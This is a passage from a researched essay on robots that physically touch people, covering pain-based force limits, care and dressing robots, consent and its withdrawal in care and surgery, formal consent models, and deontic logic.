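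The point values are also open to dispute. Somebody decided that one death equals ten serious injuries, and a pedestrian who fears paralysis more than death would disagree. The robot has no time to ask people what they fear most, as a doctor often can with a patient.

If a rescue robot pushes someone because of a false alarm, the push may be a reasonable mistake, or it may be wrongful if the owner knew the detector was poor. The robot can seldom determine which, so it should stop, call for help and keep its sensor records either way.

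### What people expect of a robot

People seem readier to accept force from robots than Asimov was. In a 2022 study, Eduardo Kochenborger Duarte and colleagues showed 304 people animated videos of violent attacks. Most accepted that a humanoid robot could use force on an attacker to protect the victim, but they were less comfortable when the defender looked like a machine.

Robots may also get more blame for doing nothing. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues asked 316 people about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. Participants expected a robot to divert the train more than they expected a human to, and blamed the robot more if it did nothing. They blamed a human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. A 2016 follow-up showed participants pictures of the robot and found this difference between robots and humans only when the robot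 looked mechanical. People judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a person.

These results suggest that manufacturers would still face criticism for a robot that never touches anyone. They are weaker evidence about rescue, where the robot injures the person it is trying to save, because the people in the stories were attackers or victims sacrificed for others. Survey participants also know for certain what would have happened without the robot, whereas a pedestrian left with a broken wrist usually never finds out whether the robot saved them from a car.

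## Care and physiotherapy robots: touch, pain and resistance

A care robot nearly always has time to ask for consent, unlike a rescue robot, which may have only a second to act. But washing and dressing one person takes dozens of separate touches, so the robot would have to ask constantly. Human carers judge consent from the person's movements as they work. A man who lifts his arm towards a sleeve has agreed to be dressed, and if he pulls the arm back, he has probably stopped agreeing.

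Many people who need this help also gain and lose capacity during the day. A woman with dementia may be able to decide after breakfast whether to have a bath, but not in the evening, so her "yes" in the morning is weak evidence that she agrees to a bath at night.

Most of these touches injure nobody, and the important question is whether the person wants them. Engineers have mostly worked on how hard a robot may press, which is easier to measure.

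### How researchers measured pain limits

The best-known limits on contact pressure and force are for factory robots that work beside people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published them in 2016 in technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which sets maximums for each region of the body. The current standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025, adopts them unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The maximums for contact lasting under half a second are at least twice as high as those for slow squeezing.

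The slow-contact pressure limits come from tests at the University of Mainz on 100 healthy adults, at 29 points on the body. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe later tests in Magdeburg with the same apparatus. A supervisor turned a crank that pushed a small metal block against the volunteer, who wore a sleep mask and headphones playing nature sounds. When the volunteer felt slight pain, they pressed a switch and the block sprang back. To imitate collisions, the researchers swung a pendulum at the volunteer a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". The researchers left out the neck muscle because a blow there might make someone faint.

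The official limit is the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three quarters of them would have felt slight pain by the time a robot reached it.

The table gives some of the values. A newton (N) is roughly the weight of a 100-gram bar of chocolate. The forces are the Magdeburg team's own proposals.

| Body region | ISO/TS 15066 pressure limit, slow contact (N/cm²) | Magdeburg pressure result, slow contact (N/cm²) | Proposed force limit, slow contact (N) | Proposed force limit, brief contact (N) |
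|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 100 | 130 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Lower back | 210 | 70 | 100 | 200 |
| Forearm muscle | 190 | 60 | 100 | 170 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 | 160 | 220 |

On soft parts of the body, the Magdeburg pressures are about a third of the official ones. The Magdeburg figures come from only 11 people, but a South Korean study reached similar results. Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz figures do not represent actual pain thresholds and recommended replacing them, but the 2025 standard kept them. A project to revise the thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a page from the German standards body DIN.

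To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat flesh as a spring. The highest permitted speed is

*v* = (*F* / √*k*) × √(1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ)

where *F* is the force limit, *k* the stiffness of the tissue, and *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose a robot arm with an effective mass of 8 kg hits a forearm, for which ISO assumes 2 kg, and the tissue has a stiffness of 40 N per millimetre. With the proposed 170 N for brief contact, the robot may move at 0.67 metres per second. If the forearm is trapped against a bed rail, it cannot recoil, so 1/*m*ₕ drops out and the 100 N limit for slow contact applies. The permitted speed falls to 0.18 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO's collision model makes no separate allowance for a trapped limb. People lying in bed or strapped into a wheelchair have little room to recoil.

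### Limits made for accidents

DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German accident insurers who paid for much of this research, explains that the limits exist because nobody can rule out a collision when people and robots share a workspace. If one happens, the strain on the person should be low and tolerable. The worker does not want this contact and gains nothing from it, whereas in care work the robot's task is to touch the person.

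ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the catalogue entry for ISO 10218-2, excludes medical uses and "healthcare of a person", but care researchers still borrow the pain limits.

These pain-based limits can be too strict or too permissive for care work. A physiotherapist may have good reason to go past the onset of pain, while a resident who does not want to be touched may refuse a contact of two newtons. The Magdeburg volunteers were also healthy and about 40 years old on average. An 85-year-old's skin may tear at a force that hardly hurts, and someone who has lost feeling in a leg after a stroke may be injured without any pain. The tests also applied brief pressure straight into the skin, whereas a sponge rubs across it repeatedly.

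ISO has a separate standard for robots outside industry and medicine. *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014) covers mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. A second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting final approval in June 2026. It addresses physical contact between robots and people but excludes medical robots.

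### Lifting and transfer

A 70 kg person presses on whatever lifts them with a force of about 690 N. That is more than four times the force proposed for a thigh, but a sling that spreads it over 2,000 square centimetres produces a pressure of only about 0.35 N/cm², which is comfortable for a few minutes. A factory force limit would rule out the lift. The main dangers are that the robot will drop the person or let them slip, twist a stiff joint, or drag fragile skin across a surface.

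In 2015 the Japanese research institute RIKEN showed a bear-faced robot that picked people up in padded arms, but it never went on sale. The Japanese company Fuji did sell a simpler machine, called Hug. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff at a Japanese care home give up on Hug after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. To use Hug, the person leans forward onto a padded rest, and the machine raises them from the seat. A carer stands beside them throughout and notices if they wince. Load sensors could detect that someone is slipping or struggling, but they could hardly tell hip pain from anxiety.

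A lifting robot cannot let go the moment someone says "stop". As with the Canadian patient who withdrew consent during a scan, what should happen next depends on whether stopping at once is dangerous. Usually the robot should pause and lower the person to the nearest safe surface, which may be the bed they have just left. Using straps also needs a legal basis. A strap or seat belt that a confused man cannot undo probably counts as restraint under the Mental Capacity Act, even if he sits quietly.

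ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft of the new ISO 13482, contained no requirements for transporting people. A company building a robot to carry residents from bed to chair may therefore have to rely on other rules, such as those for patient hoists.

### Washing and dressing

Robots that wash people are still at the laboratory stage. Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, write that current systems lack the safety and reliability the work requires. They recorded three clinicians washing six able-bodied people aged 22 to 31. The clinicians wore gloves with 65 pressure sensors each and washed some body parts with mild pressure and again with strong pressure, deciding for themselves what "mild" and "strong" meant. An ethics board's restrictions excluded the chest and pelvis, which carers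 have to wash every day.

A robot hand then repeated the movements on a mannequin. When it simply replayed them, it often lost contact or pressed too hard, so the team had it move towards the body until the total pressure matched the recording, and back off if the pressure went higher. The method copies a pressure that one young volunteer tolerated, and an older person with bruised arms would need a different pressure.

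Madan, Lin and colleagues (*PrioriTouch*, 2025) tried to set limits for each person. They first asked 98 people, with an average age of 58, where they would accept a robot's touch. Arms, hands and back were the most acceptable for practical help, and few people chose the buttocks or genitals. The comfort limit for each region is 70% of its pain limit, multiplied by how often people chose that region relative to the most popular one. A region chosen half as often as the most popular one therefore gets 35% of its pain limit. The formula uses answers about permission to set limits on force, but a person who does not want a robot to touch her thigh wants no contact there, rather than lighter contact.

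If the person being washed says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot moves away, lowers the limit for the abdomen, and resumes once it has found a better plan in simulation. Seven of the eight people who tried this controller preferred it to a simpler one, but none of the eight had a visible mobility limitation. Moving away first is sensible, but the published procedure doesn't include asking whether the person still wants to be washed before the robot resumes.

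Dressing robots are further along in development. In Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, a robot pulled sleeves onto 12 people aged 21 to 39 while they moved their arms. Over 168 trials with the new controller, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average. The robot stopped if the force passed 18 N, if the person asked, or if it made no progress for ten steps of about a second each.

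The participants' movements represented tremors, muscle spasms and changes of posture, and the researchers trained the robot to keep going despite movements they call "non-cooperative". This skill helps a man with a tremor who wants his jacket on, but it also lets the robot override a man who is refusing the jacket. In both cases the robot measures an arm pulling away from a sleeve, so it needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as what the man says or whether he pulls away again after a pause.

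Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, treat forces up to 15 N as normal, 15 to 35 N as a possible snag and anything higher as hazardous. They based these ranges on 28 trials in which an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy people imitating the stiff arms of stroke patients. Above 35 N, the robot pauses and asks the person to choose between freeing the garment, letting the robot try and ending the task. If the person reports pain, the robot slows down in stages and abandons the task if the pain continues. The person has to type these messages, which is hard with one arm in a sleeve. Slowing down is a fair response to a report of pain, but the robot should end the task the first time the person says "stop". The two teams' stopping forces differ by a factor of almost two.

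### Exercise that hurts

After a stroke, muscles may tighten until a joint hardly moves, and stretching them can hurt a lot. The resistance is often involuntary, so it doesn't show that the patient wants to stop. In spasticity, a common result of damage to the brain or spinal cord, a muscle resists more the faster it is stretched. A machine has to work against some resistance to treat these patients, but forcing the joint could tear tissue. In 2002 Li-Qun Zhang and colleagues described an ankle-stretching device that handled this by slowing as the joint resisted more, then holding the foot for a while at the end of its range.

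A robot that stretches a stroke patient's limb cannot tell how much the stretch hurts. A therapist can agree on a pain limit with the patient beforehand, for example five out of ten, and watch the patient's face. A robot can enforce a maximum torque and give the patient a stop button, which has to be under the hand that still works. A spoken "stop" is not enough, because about a third of stroke patients have trouble with language.

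In 2020, Jule Bessler and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of stationary robots for walking therapy, covering 985 patients, and found at least 169 harmful events connected with the devices. Damage to skin and soft tissue was the most common, mainly from cuffs and harnesses. Only 18 of the studies reported any such events, and many gave few details, so the true rate is unknown.

Patients who agree to painful treatment need to know what the pain is likely to achieve. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lisa Harvey and colleagues covered 49 studies of stretching with 2,135 participants. In people with neurological conditions, stretching improved joint movement by only about two degrees in the short term. A patient who isn't told this has little basis for deciding whether to accept the pain. For a patient who lacks capacity, such a small benefit makes it hard to argue that painful daily stretching is in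 their best interests.

The standard for these machines is IEC 80601-2-78, published in 2019 and amended in 2024. It covers medical robots that physically interact with patients to restore, assess or support impaired movement. Like the standard for surgical robots, it builds on the general standard for electrical medical equipment. It leaves the choice of therapeutic force largely to the manufacturer's risk assessment and the clinician.

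### Massage

Massage customers sometimes want pain. The American company Aescape has put massage tables with two robotic arms in gyms and hotels. The customer lies face down while cameras map the body, and can change the pressure during the session on a touchscreen under the face. Someone who likes a deep massage may increase the pressure at the point where the volunteers in Magdeburg pressed their switch. A therapist who puts 15 kg of body weight on a customer's back exceeds the 100 N limit proposed for slow contact with the back.

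Consent works well for a robot massage in a gym because the customer is awake, paying and in control of the force. Force sensors can also detect muscles tensing, but not whether the customer minds. The legal difficulty is bruising, because a gym massage is not obviously medical treatment. A company that knew its deepest setting regularly bruised people could not safely rely on their consent alone. It also has to consider customers who take blood thinners and bruise far more easily than they expect.

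### When a person with dementia resists washing

Suppose an 84-year-old woman with dementia shouts and pushes the sponge away while a carer is washing her. If she can still make this decision, she has refused, and the carer must stop even if her family wants her clean. If she cannot, her resistance does not oblige the carer to stop as a refusal would, but it is good evidence of what she wants. People who work in dementia care use the word "assent" for the willing cooperation of someone who cannot give legal consent, and she is plainly not assenting.

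She may also be in pain. In a Norwegian trial published in 2011, Bettina Husebo and colleagues studied 352 nursing-home residents with dementia and disturbed behaviour. Half the units gave residents pain relief according to a fixed plan, starting mostly with paracetamol. After eight weeks, agitation was about 17% lower with the plan than with usual care, so some behaviour that staff had put down to dementia was probably a response to pain. Some care homes use PainChek, an app that can help carers spot pain by combining a checklist they fill in with automatic detection of facial movements associated with pain. Those movements are harder to detect when the person is wet and shouting in a steamy bathroom.

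Sometimes the way carers wash people provokes aggression. In 2004 Philip Sloane and colleagues reported a trial with 73 residents with dementia who became agitated when staff bathed them. Aggressive incidents fell by 53% when carers adapted the shower to the person, and by 60% when they washed the person in bed under warm, damp towels. The residents still had dementia, so the disease cannot have been the whole cause of their aggression.

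These explanations can all be true at once. She may push the sponge away because her shoulder hurts and also mean that she wants to be left alone. The carer should stop, look for pain, warm the room and try again later, perhaps with a colleague she likes. A missed wash seldom harms anybody, so the statutory tests for restraint will seldom allow a carer to hold her down to wash her. If she has faeces on broken skin, infection is a real danger. Holding her hand for a minute while a second carer cleans the wound could then be lawful, but forcing her through a whole shower would not be.

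A robot could reasonably warm the towels, wash a resident who cooperates, detect when she stops cooperating, and withdraw. Overriding her resistance is different, because the Act's protection depends on what the carer reasonably believes. A nurse who started the robot twenty minutes ago and left has no belief about what is happening now. A nurse in the room who relied partly on the robot's sensors might be protected, though no English court seems to have decided such a case. The sensible rule is that the robot may hold someone against their will only when a carer who is present instructs it to. Catching a resident who is falling needs an exception, because there is no time to wait for an instruction.

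Some people would rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger, and a robot does not get tired or angry. These are good reasons to offer a resident the robot and see whether she accepts it, but poor ones for letting it use force, since a machine that doesn't tire can keep trying long after a decent carer would have given up. However, a resident whom nobody manages to wash for two weeks is being neglected, so the robot has to fetch a person after a failed attempt or two.

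### Whether consent is the right basis

Lintvedt (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction*, argues that robotics researchers mix up two kinds of agreement. They write about consent mainly as permission to collect data, although a robot with a body also intrudes on what she calls "physical" privacy. For example, if a resident's daughter signs a form about camera recordings, the care home may treat it as consent for the robot to touch him.

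Her second, more radical claim is that valid consent to an AI-driven robot may be hard or impossible to obtain, because people cannot understand what it intends or is capable of. In many cases she thinks consent is not appropriate, since it would amount to an uninformed "yes" or "no". In a 2022 talk, *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction*, she asked who consents, how, and to what, and quoted the lawyer Roger Brownsword's warning against "lazy or casual appeals to consent". Her slides link to a news report about a chess robot in Moscow that broke the finger of a seven-year-old opponent, who had agreed to play chess but not to be gripped.

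The first claim is convincing, but the second is stronger for data than for touch. A resident can easily reach the broad understanding that English law requires, because she need not know how a neural network works to know that a machine is about to wash her back, or to find out within seconds that she hates it. She does need to know if the machine cannot detect when it is hurting her. The more serious worry is whether she is free to refuse. If the home has no human carer on the night shift, refusing the robot means staying in a wet bed, so her agreement counts for little as consent.

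The case for keeping consent rests on how people give it in everyday life. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a head waiter says "May I?", a guest holds out his arms, and the waiter takes his coat. Neither mentions the coat, but both know that the guest has not agreed to have his pockets searched. Carers and the people they wash deal with each other in much the same way. Consent of this kind can be wrongly assumed, and a robot would make that mistake more often than a human carer. In another of their examples, a nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who has never seen a doctor and, unknown to the nurse, hates being touched.

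Dropping the consent requirement would not remove such mistakes, and it would let someone else decide whether an adult with capacity has a shower this morning, when she may simply not want one.

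## How a robot can represent and check consent

Before a robot washes or operates on someone, its software needs a way to store what the person agreed to and check that the agreement still holds. Sarathy and colleagues start from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, in which plain agreement is only one of several things that can make touching someone lawful.

### Five kinds of consent

| Kind | When it exists | Example | What a robot would have to know |
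|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing | A patient holds out her arm for a blood-pressure cuff | Her state of mind, judged from what she says and does |
| Apparent | The person is not willing, but the other reasonably believes they are | A businessman shakes the hand of someone who, unknown to him, objects to touching | Local custom, and whether this person has ever objected |
| Presumed | The person has not agreed, but would probably do so if asked | A passer-by pushes a child out of traffic and the child's arm breaks | What the person would say, and why the contact is justified without asking |
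| Constructive | A reasonable person would agree, whatever this one says | A police officer takes a driver's arm to keep him away from a crash | What a reasonable person would accept, and whether the act is minor |
| Reluctant | The person goes along with it unwillingly | A patient lets a nurse change a dressing but looks away and grips the bed | How willing the person is, and whether there is an alternative |

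The last two examples adapt theirs, which involve no touching. In one of theirs, an officer makes a driver wait in his car at the scene of an accident. In the other, a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver takes a route that brings back a trauma.

Sarathy and colleagues treat actual consent as a state of mind, and words and gestures only as evidence of it. A robot therefore always acts on a belief about consent. If that belief is reasonable but wrong, the robot has only apparent consent. They say actual consent can remove the wrong from an act, while apparent consent permits an act that "still remains morally wrong". Apparent consent is therefore closer to an excuse than to a justification. A robot that shakes the hand of someone who hates being touched should apologise when it finds out, even if it followed all its rules.

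Constructive consent applies even when the person refuses, which is why it has been called controversial. It would be dangerous for a care robot to use this category, because a resident who refuses a bath is usually refusing something a reasonable person would accept, so the robot could treat the resident as consenting. Calling presumed consent "consent" can also mislead. Lord Goff relied on necessity to justify dragging a man out of traffic, and a robot that logged the same rescue as consent would record an agreement the man never gave.

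They propose software that can interrupt even the robot's reflexes, such as approaching people or looking at them, when consent changes. They also propose rules that connect cues to actions. A cue may grant, deny or revoke consent, attach a condition to it, or postpone the decision, as when a diner covers his glass and says "not yet". If a washing robot treated "not yet" as "no", it would not return later.

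The software would also need background knowledge about roles. A hospital cleaner may throw away a patient's empty food containers without asking, but not the greeting cards beside them. In an emergency, the robot would have to settle conflicts between norms in time to act. Sarathy and colleagues built none of this, and they leave open how finely a robot should divide its actions. Few people would want to approve every joint movement, but "help me wash" doesn't specify which parts of the body the robot may touch.

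### What a formal model should capture

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) objects that AI systems treat consent as a label, with no way to reason about it. He lists nine criteria for valid consent and groups them under three standards borrowed from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The objective criteria are that the person communicates consent and does so without coercion. The subjective criteria are that they are mentally fit, intend to consent, pay attention and have true beliefs about the relevant facts. The practical criteria are that they meet legal conditions, such as a minimum age, and that the other party neither dominates nor misleads them.

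Singh also wants a model to include "consentability", the power to give a particular kind of consent. The man whose ear the tattooist removed had agreed to it, so a robot that checked only for agreement would have gone ahead, even though the law gave him no power to make the removal lawful.

*Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) describes a doctoral project on representing consent in software. One of its questions is where one consent ends and another begins. For example, if someone lets her software assistant send meeting invitations and pass that permission to other assistants, has she given up the right to decide who comes? Planned work includes comparing the model of consent with people's intuitions and studying consent that several people have to give together.

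*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) defines a consent as a giver, a receiver, a set of agreed norms, the receiver's stated goal and one action. The norms usually include an authorisation, with conditions for when it starts and expires, and a commitment by the receiver to achieve the goal. If any component changes, the robot needs a new consent. For example, a resident could authorise a robot to wash her arm from when she is seated until she is dressed, and the robot would commit to getting the arm clean.

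Consent starts under negotiation. It becomes active if the two sides agree and is deferred if they don't. Active consent can end up honoured, violated, unrealised because it expired before the robot acted, or open to renegotiation because one side withdrew.

Apeiron and colleagues developed the model around Facebook's use of photographs, and it needs changes to fit surgery. It counts consent as violated if the party who received it performs the action but does not reach the goal. A surgeon who operates competently but fails to cure the patient would therefore have violated the patient's consent, which is not the law anywhere. The stated goal should be a properly performed operation, because no surgeon can promise a cure. *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis, has tested the model in simulations, but with software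 agents sharing resources.

### The consent tuple and the severity score

Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, deals with robots that pass tasks to one another. The proposal stores consent as a tuple, an ordered list of six fields:

1. the person who consents
2. the types of action they allow
3. the places or body regions where they allow them
4. the start and end times
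5. the exclusions, meaning actions they have ruled out
6. whether the robot may delegate, which is "no" unless the person says otherwise.

In the main example, a patient agrees to let a robot nurse help with her daily care. The nurse delegates medicine delivery to a pharmacy robot, which assigns a bedside robot to administer the medicine. Three hours after the patient agreed, the bedside robot is about to give her oral medicine but has no information about that conversation.

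The system decides whether to ask her again by multiplying each of four numbers between 0 and 1 by a weight and adding the results. The numbers measure how irreversible the act is, how much time has passed (as a share of an eight-hour maximum), how long the chain is (as a share of five steps), and how ambiguous the original consent was. If the total exceeds 0.45, the robot must ask. Haklidir also scores moving a pillow for comparison.

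| Term | Weight | Medicine: value | Medicine: weighted | Pillow: value | Pillow: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Time since consent | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Length of chain | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Ambiguity | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | | | **0.495** | | **0.215** |

The robot asks before giving the medicine but moves the pillow without asking. All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has calibrated the weights or the threshold, and Haklidir calls the notation "conceptual scaffolding". Small changes reverse the result. With the other values fixed, the robot could give the medicine without asking during the first 72 minutes after the patient agreed, but not later.

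The first check of the tuple is enough to stop the medicine, because "daily care" did not include it. Relying on the score alone would be dangerous, since low values can offset a high one and the score has no term for exclusions. If the patient had told the robots to leave her pillow alone, moving it would still score 0.215. The software should check the tuple first, then use the score only to decide whether to ask again about something the tuple allows.

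A separate measure, "scope creep", is the share of the last robot's permissions that fall outside the original consent. It counts all permissions equally, so if one of the robot's eight permissions is unauthorised, the result is 0.125 whether that permission is for combing hair or giving an injection.

Haklidir and Apeiron also disagree about how long consent lasts. For Haklidir it decays as the hours pass, whereas for Apeiron and colleagues it lasts until someone changes it or a stated condition ends it. English practice is closer to Apeiron's view. The Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009) treats consent as valid indefinitely unless the patient withdraws it, but advises asking again if there is new information or the patient's condition has changed significantly. Elapsed time is a rough sign that something may have changed, and a more reliable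 one for a resident whose capacity comes and goes during the day.

Doctors may delegate asking for consent, but according to the guide, the delegate must know enough about the treatment to answer the patient's questions, or the consent may be invalid. By that standard, a robot nurse that cannot explain the medicine should not collect consent on behalf of the pharmacy robot.

### Consent before the anaesthetic

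Haklidir also sorts actions into three tiers by how reversible they are. Moving a cup is reversible, giving non-critical medicine is partly reversible, and making an incision is irreversible. The irreversible tier also includes discarding things and touching a vulnerable person. Before any act in that tier, the robot must get fresh consent directly from a human, whatever the score.

If the patient herself must renew her consent before each cut, a robot could not operate on her under general anaesthetic. An unconscious casualty could not consent even once. If the surgeon may answer instead, the operation can go ahead, but the surgeon's approval is not the patient's consent and should not be recorded as such. A robot washing a frail resident would have to ask before every touch, and Haklidir warns that people who get too many requests start agreeing out of habit.

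The Department of Health's guide suggests a way to amend the rule. It advises clinicians to seek consent well before a major procedure, then check just before the start that the patient still agrees. For irreversible acts, a robot could follow these rules:

1. If someone can ask the person, the robot needs their consent to the procedure, confirmed shortly before it begins. This covers every act that belongs to the procedure.
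2. If the person then loses consciousness as planned, the confirmed consent continues to apply. If the risks or benefits change materially, the robot pauses where it safely can and a clinician decides.
3. The robot must not add anything that the person refused beforehand. It may add something else only if a clinician decides that it is in the person's best interests and that waiting for them to wake would be unreasonable.
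4. If nobody could ask the person at all, as in a cardiac arrest, the robot needs another legal ground, such as necessity, and must still respect any refusal it knows of.

The third rule follows the guide closely. If a woman said before a biopsy that she did not want a mastectomy whatever the result, the surgeon must respect that.

The tuple would need extra fields for the legal ground and for whoever made the decision. Without them, software might fill the consent field with something it had inferred, which Haklidir calls consent "fabrication".

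### What a record cannot establish

A robot can quickly compare a planned act with the scope, times and exclusions in a consent record, but it cannot tell from the record whether the consent was valid. Even a signature is only evidence of consent, according to the Department of Health's guide. A record could fully settle perhaps two of Singh's nine criteria, namely whether the person communicated something and whether they were old enough.

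A record can include someone else's judgement about a resident's capacity. If a nurse wrote at ten past nine that a resident could decide about her bath, the robot can check that the entry is recent and concerns baths, but it still depends on the nurse having been right. Pressure is harder to record, and Haklidir admits that the system cannot detect whether a resident agreed because she depends on the staff. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) notes that a system may also shape the answer through the options it offers. A robot that asks "Shall I wash you now or in ten minutes?" may record consent from someone who wanted neither.

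*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes better records for software agents that accept one another's terms of service. A timestamp proves only that an agent accepted the terms, so proving adherence requires an entry for each action that cites the clause the agent considered. Before each touch, a bedside robot could likewise log the permission it was relying on. The log would help investigators reconstruct a mistake, but it would not show that the patient had understood anything.

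Even a complete record should therefore never outweigh what the person is saying or doing now.

### Withdrawal in the middle of an action

Neither model handles someone withdrawing consent during an action. Haklidir leaves this to future work. In the model of Apeiron and colleagues, withdrawal ends the consent, but each action is a single step with no duration, so a person can cancel a wash before it starts but can't interrupt it.

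The robot first has to recognise that a person is withdrawing consent. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a language interface for robots that touch people. It turns remarks such as "gentler" into changes of force or speed, and has a separate signal for "stop". But its instructions to the language model list "I'm sore" among the remarks to ignore, because the remark contains no clear directive. The Department of Health's guide advises practitioners to stop if at all possible when a patient objects, and to find out what is wrong. An apparent objection may be a cry of pain, and reassurance may be enough for the patient to agree to continue. A robot should likewise pause and ask when someone says "I'm sore", and the interface already has a signal for requesting clarification.

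Medical Protection's *Withdrawing consent* advises doctors to stop a procedure "as soon as it is safe to do so" when a patient withdraws consent. It applies the same rule when patients without capacity show that they want a procedure to stop because of pain or discomfort.

If a man says "stop" while a robot is carrying him in a sling from his bed to a wheelchair, the robot still has to put him down safely. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for controlling what robots are authorised to do, warns that withdrawing authority in mid-transfer may cause the harm that the controls are meant to prevent. Under the proposal, the robot slows down and brings the person to a safe, supported position before it loses any more authority. If nobody can take over in time, the robot makes a controlled stop. A breach of a hard safety limit may require an emergency stop at any point.

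Stopping includes lowering the man onto the nearest safe surface, but carrying him on to a wheelchair further away, just because that was the plan, is continuing without his consent.

The kind of stop matters too, because cutting the power could drop the man unless the brakes hold. *Physical AI* (2026) explains the three stop categories in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. But holding still is also wrong if an arm is pressing someone against a bed rail. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes an arm that can instead back away from the contact, or support only its own weight so that it doesn't clamp the person.

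During surgery under local anaesthetic, a patient may say "stop" just after the robot has cut a blood vessel. The robot should make no new cuts, but it should close the vessel before withdrawing. According to the Department of Health's guide, practitioners may be entitled to continue while stopping would endanger the patient's life. This is hard to reconcile with a competent adult's right to refuse even life-saving treatment. One explanation is that pain or panic may have temporarily taken away her capacity. Another is that by agreeing to the cut she also agreed to have it closed, which is more convincing if somebody told her so beforehand. A robot's consent record should therefore include an exit plan that the patient has heard, listing the points where the robot can stop at once and what it will do before stopping at any other point.

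When several robots share a task, "stop" also has to reach the one touching the patient. Haklidir regards relaying it reliably from robot to robot as an unsolved engineering problem. It would be safer for the robot touching the patient to detect "stop" directly.

Restarting a procedure after it has stopped requires a new decision. In *Ciarlariello et al. v. Schacter et al* (1993), the case of the interrupted scan, the Supreme Court of Canada held that doctors must tell the patient about any material change in the risks before she agrees to resume. The arm in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes* begins its recovery procedure when someone pushes it with more than 10 newtons after it has stopped. If a care robot worked this way, a resident who was still trying to push the arm away could restart it.

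## Exceptions and violations in deontic logic

A consent record can show that a patient agreed to an incision, but a robot also needs a rule that connects this agreement to the ban on injuring people. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, is the oldest formal tool for writing such rules. Its standard version cannot distinguish a surgeon, whose incision is an exception to the ban, from a murderer who violates the ban but kills gently. Most proposed repairs handle either exceptions or violations well, and combining their strengths is still a research problem.

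### The standard system

Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951. The standard system that grew out of his work adds an operator, O, to the ordinary logic of "not", "and" and "if", where O*p* means that *p* is obligatory. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite isn't. This is only weak permission, the absence of a prohibition. A rule that lets a surgeon cut once the patient has consented grants a strong permission, which the standard system cannot distinguish from weak permission.

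The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists two axioms and a rule that the system adds to ordinary logic. The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

- O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is obligatory together with its opposite, so duties never conflict.
- Anything that logic alone can prove is obligatory. Logicians keep this odd rule mostly for convenience.

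Together these imply that if an act is obligatory, so is anything that logically follows from it. If *q* follows from *p*, logic alone proves *p* → *q*, so *p* → *q* is obligatory. The first axiom then turns a duty to do *p* into a duty to do *q*. A nurse who must wash and dry a patient must therefore wash him. But a nurse who must dress a wound must also "dress it or leave it open", and she could apparently fulfil that duty by leaving it open. Alf Ross noticed this problem in 1941, using the example of a duty to post a letter, which implies a duty to post it or burn it.

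Logicians interpret the system with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is acceptable if everything obligatory in our world happens there, and there is always at least one such world. An act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, and permitted if it happens in at least one. Since nobody in an acceptable world breaks any of our duties, we can't use these worlds to determine what a wrongdoer should do next.

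### The gentle murderer

James Forrester published the best-known demonstration of this problem in 1984. Let *k* stand for "Smith kills Jones" and *g* for "Smith kills Jones gently".

1. Smith ought not to kill Jones: O¬*k*.
2. If Smith kills Jones, he ought to kill him gently: *k* → O*g*.
3. Smith kills Jones: *k*.
4. So Smith ought to kill Jones gently: O*g*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. Killing someone gently entails killing him: *g* → *k*.
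6. So Smith ought to kill Jones: O*k*, from lines 4 and 5, because obligation passes to logical consequences.

The conclusion contradicts the ban on killing, given the axiom that duties cannot conflict. Giving up that axiom would not help much, because the remaining rules combine the two duties into one duty to both kill and not kill. Anything follows from a contradiction, so everything becomes obligatory, which logicians call deontic explosion.

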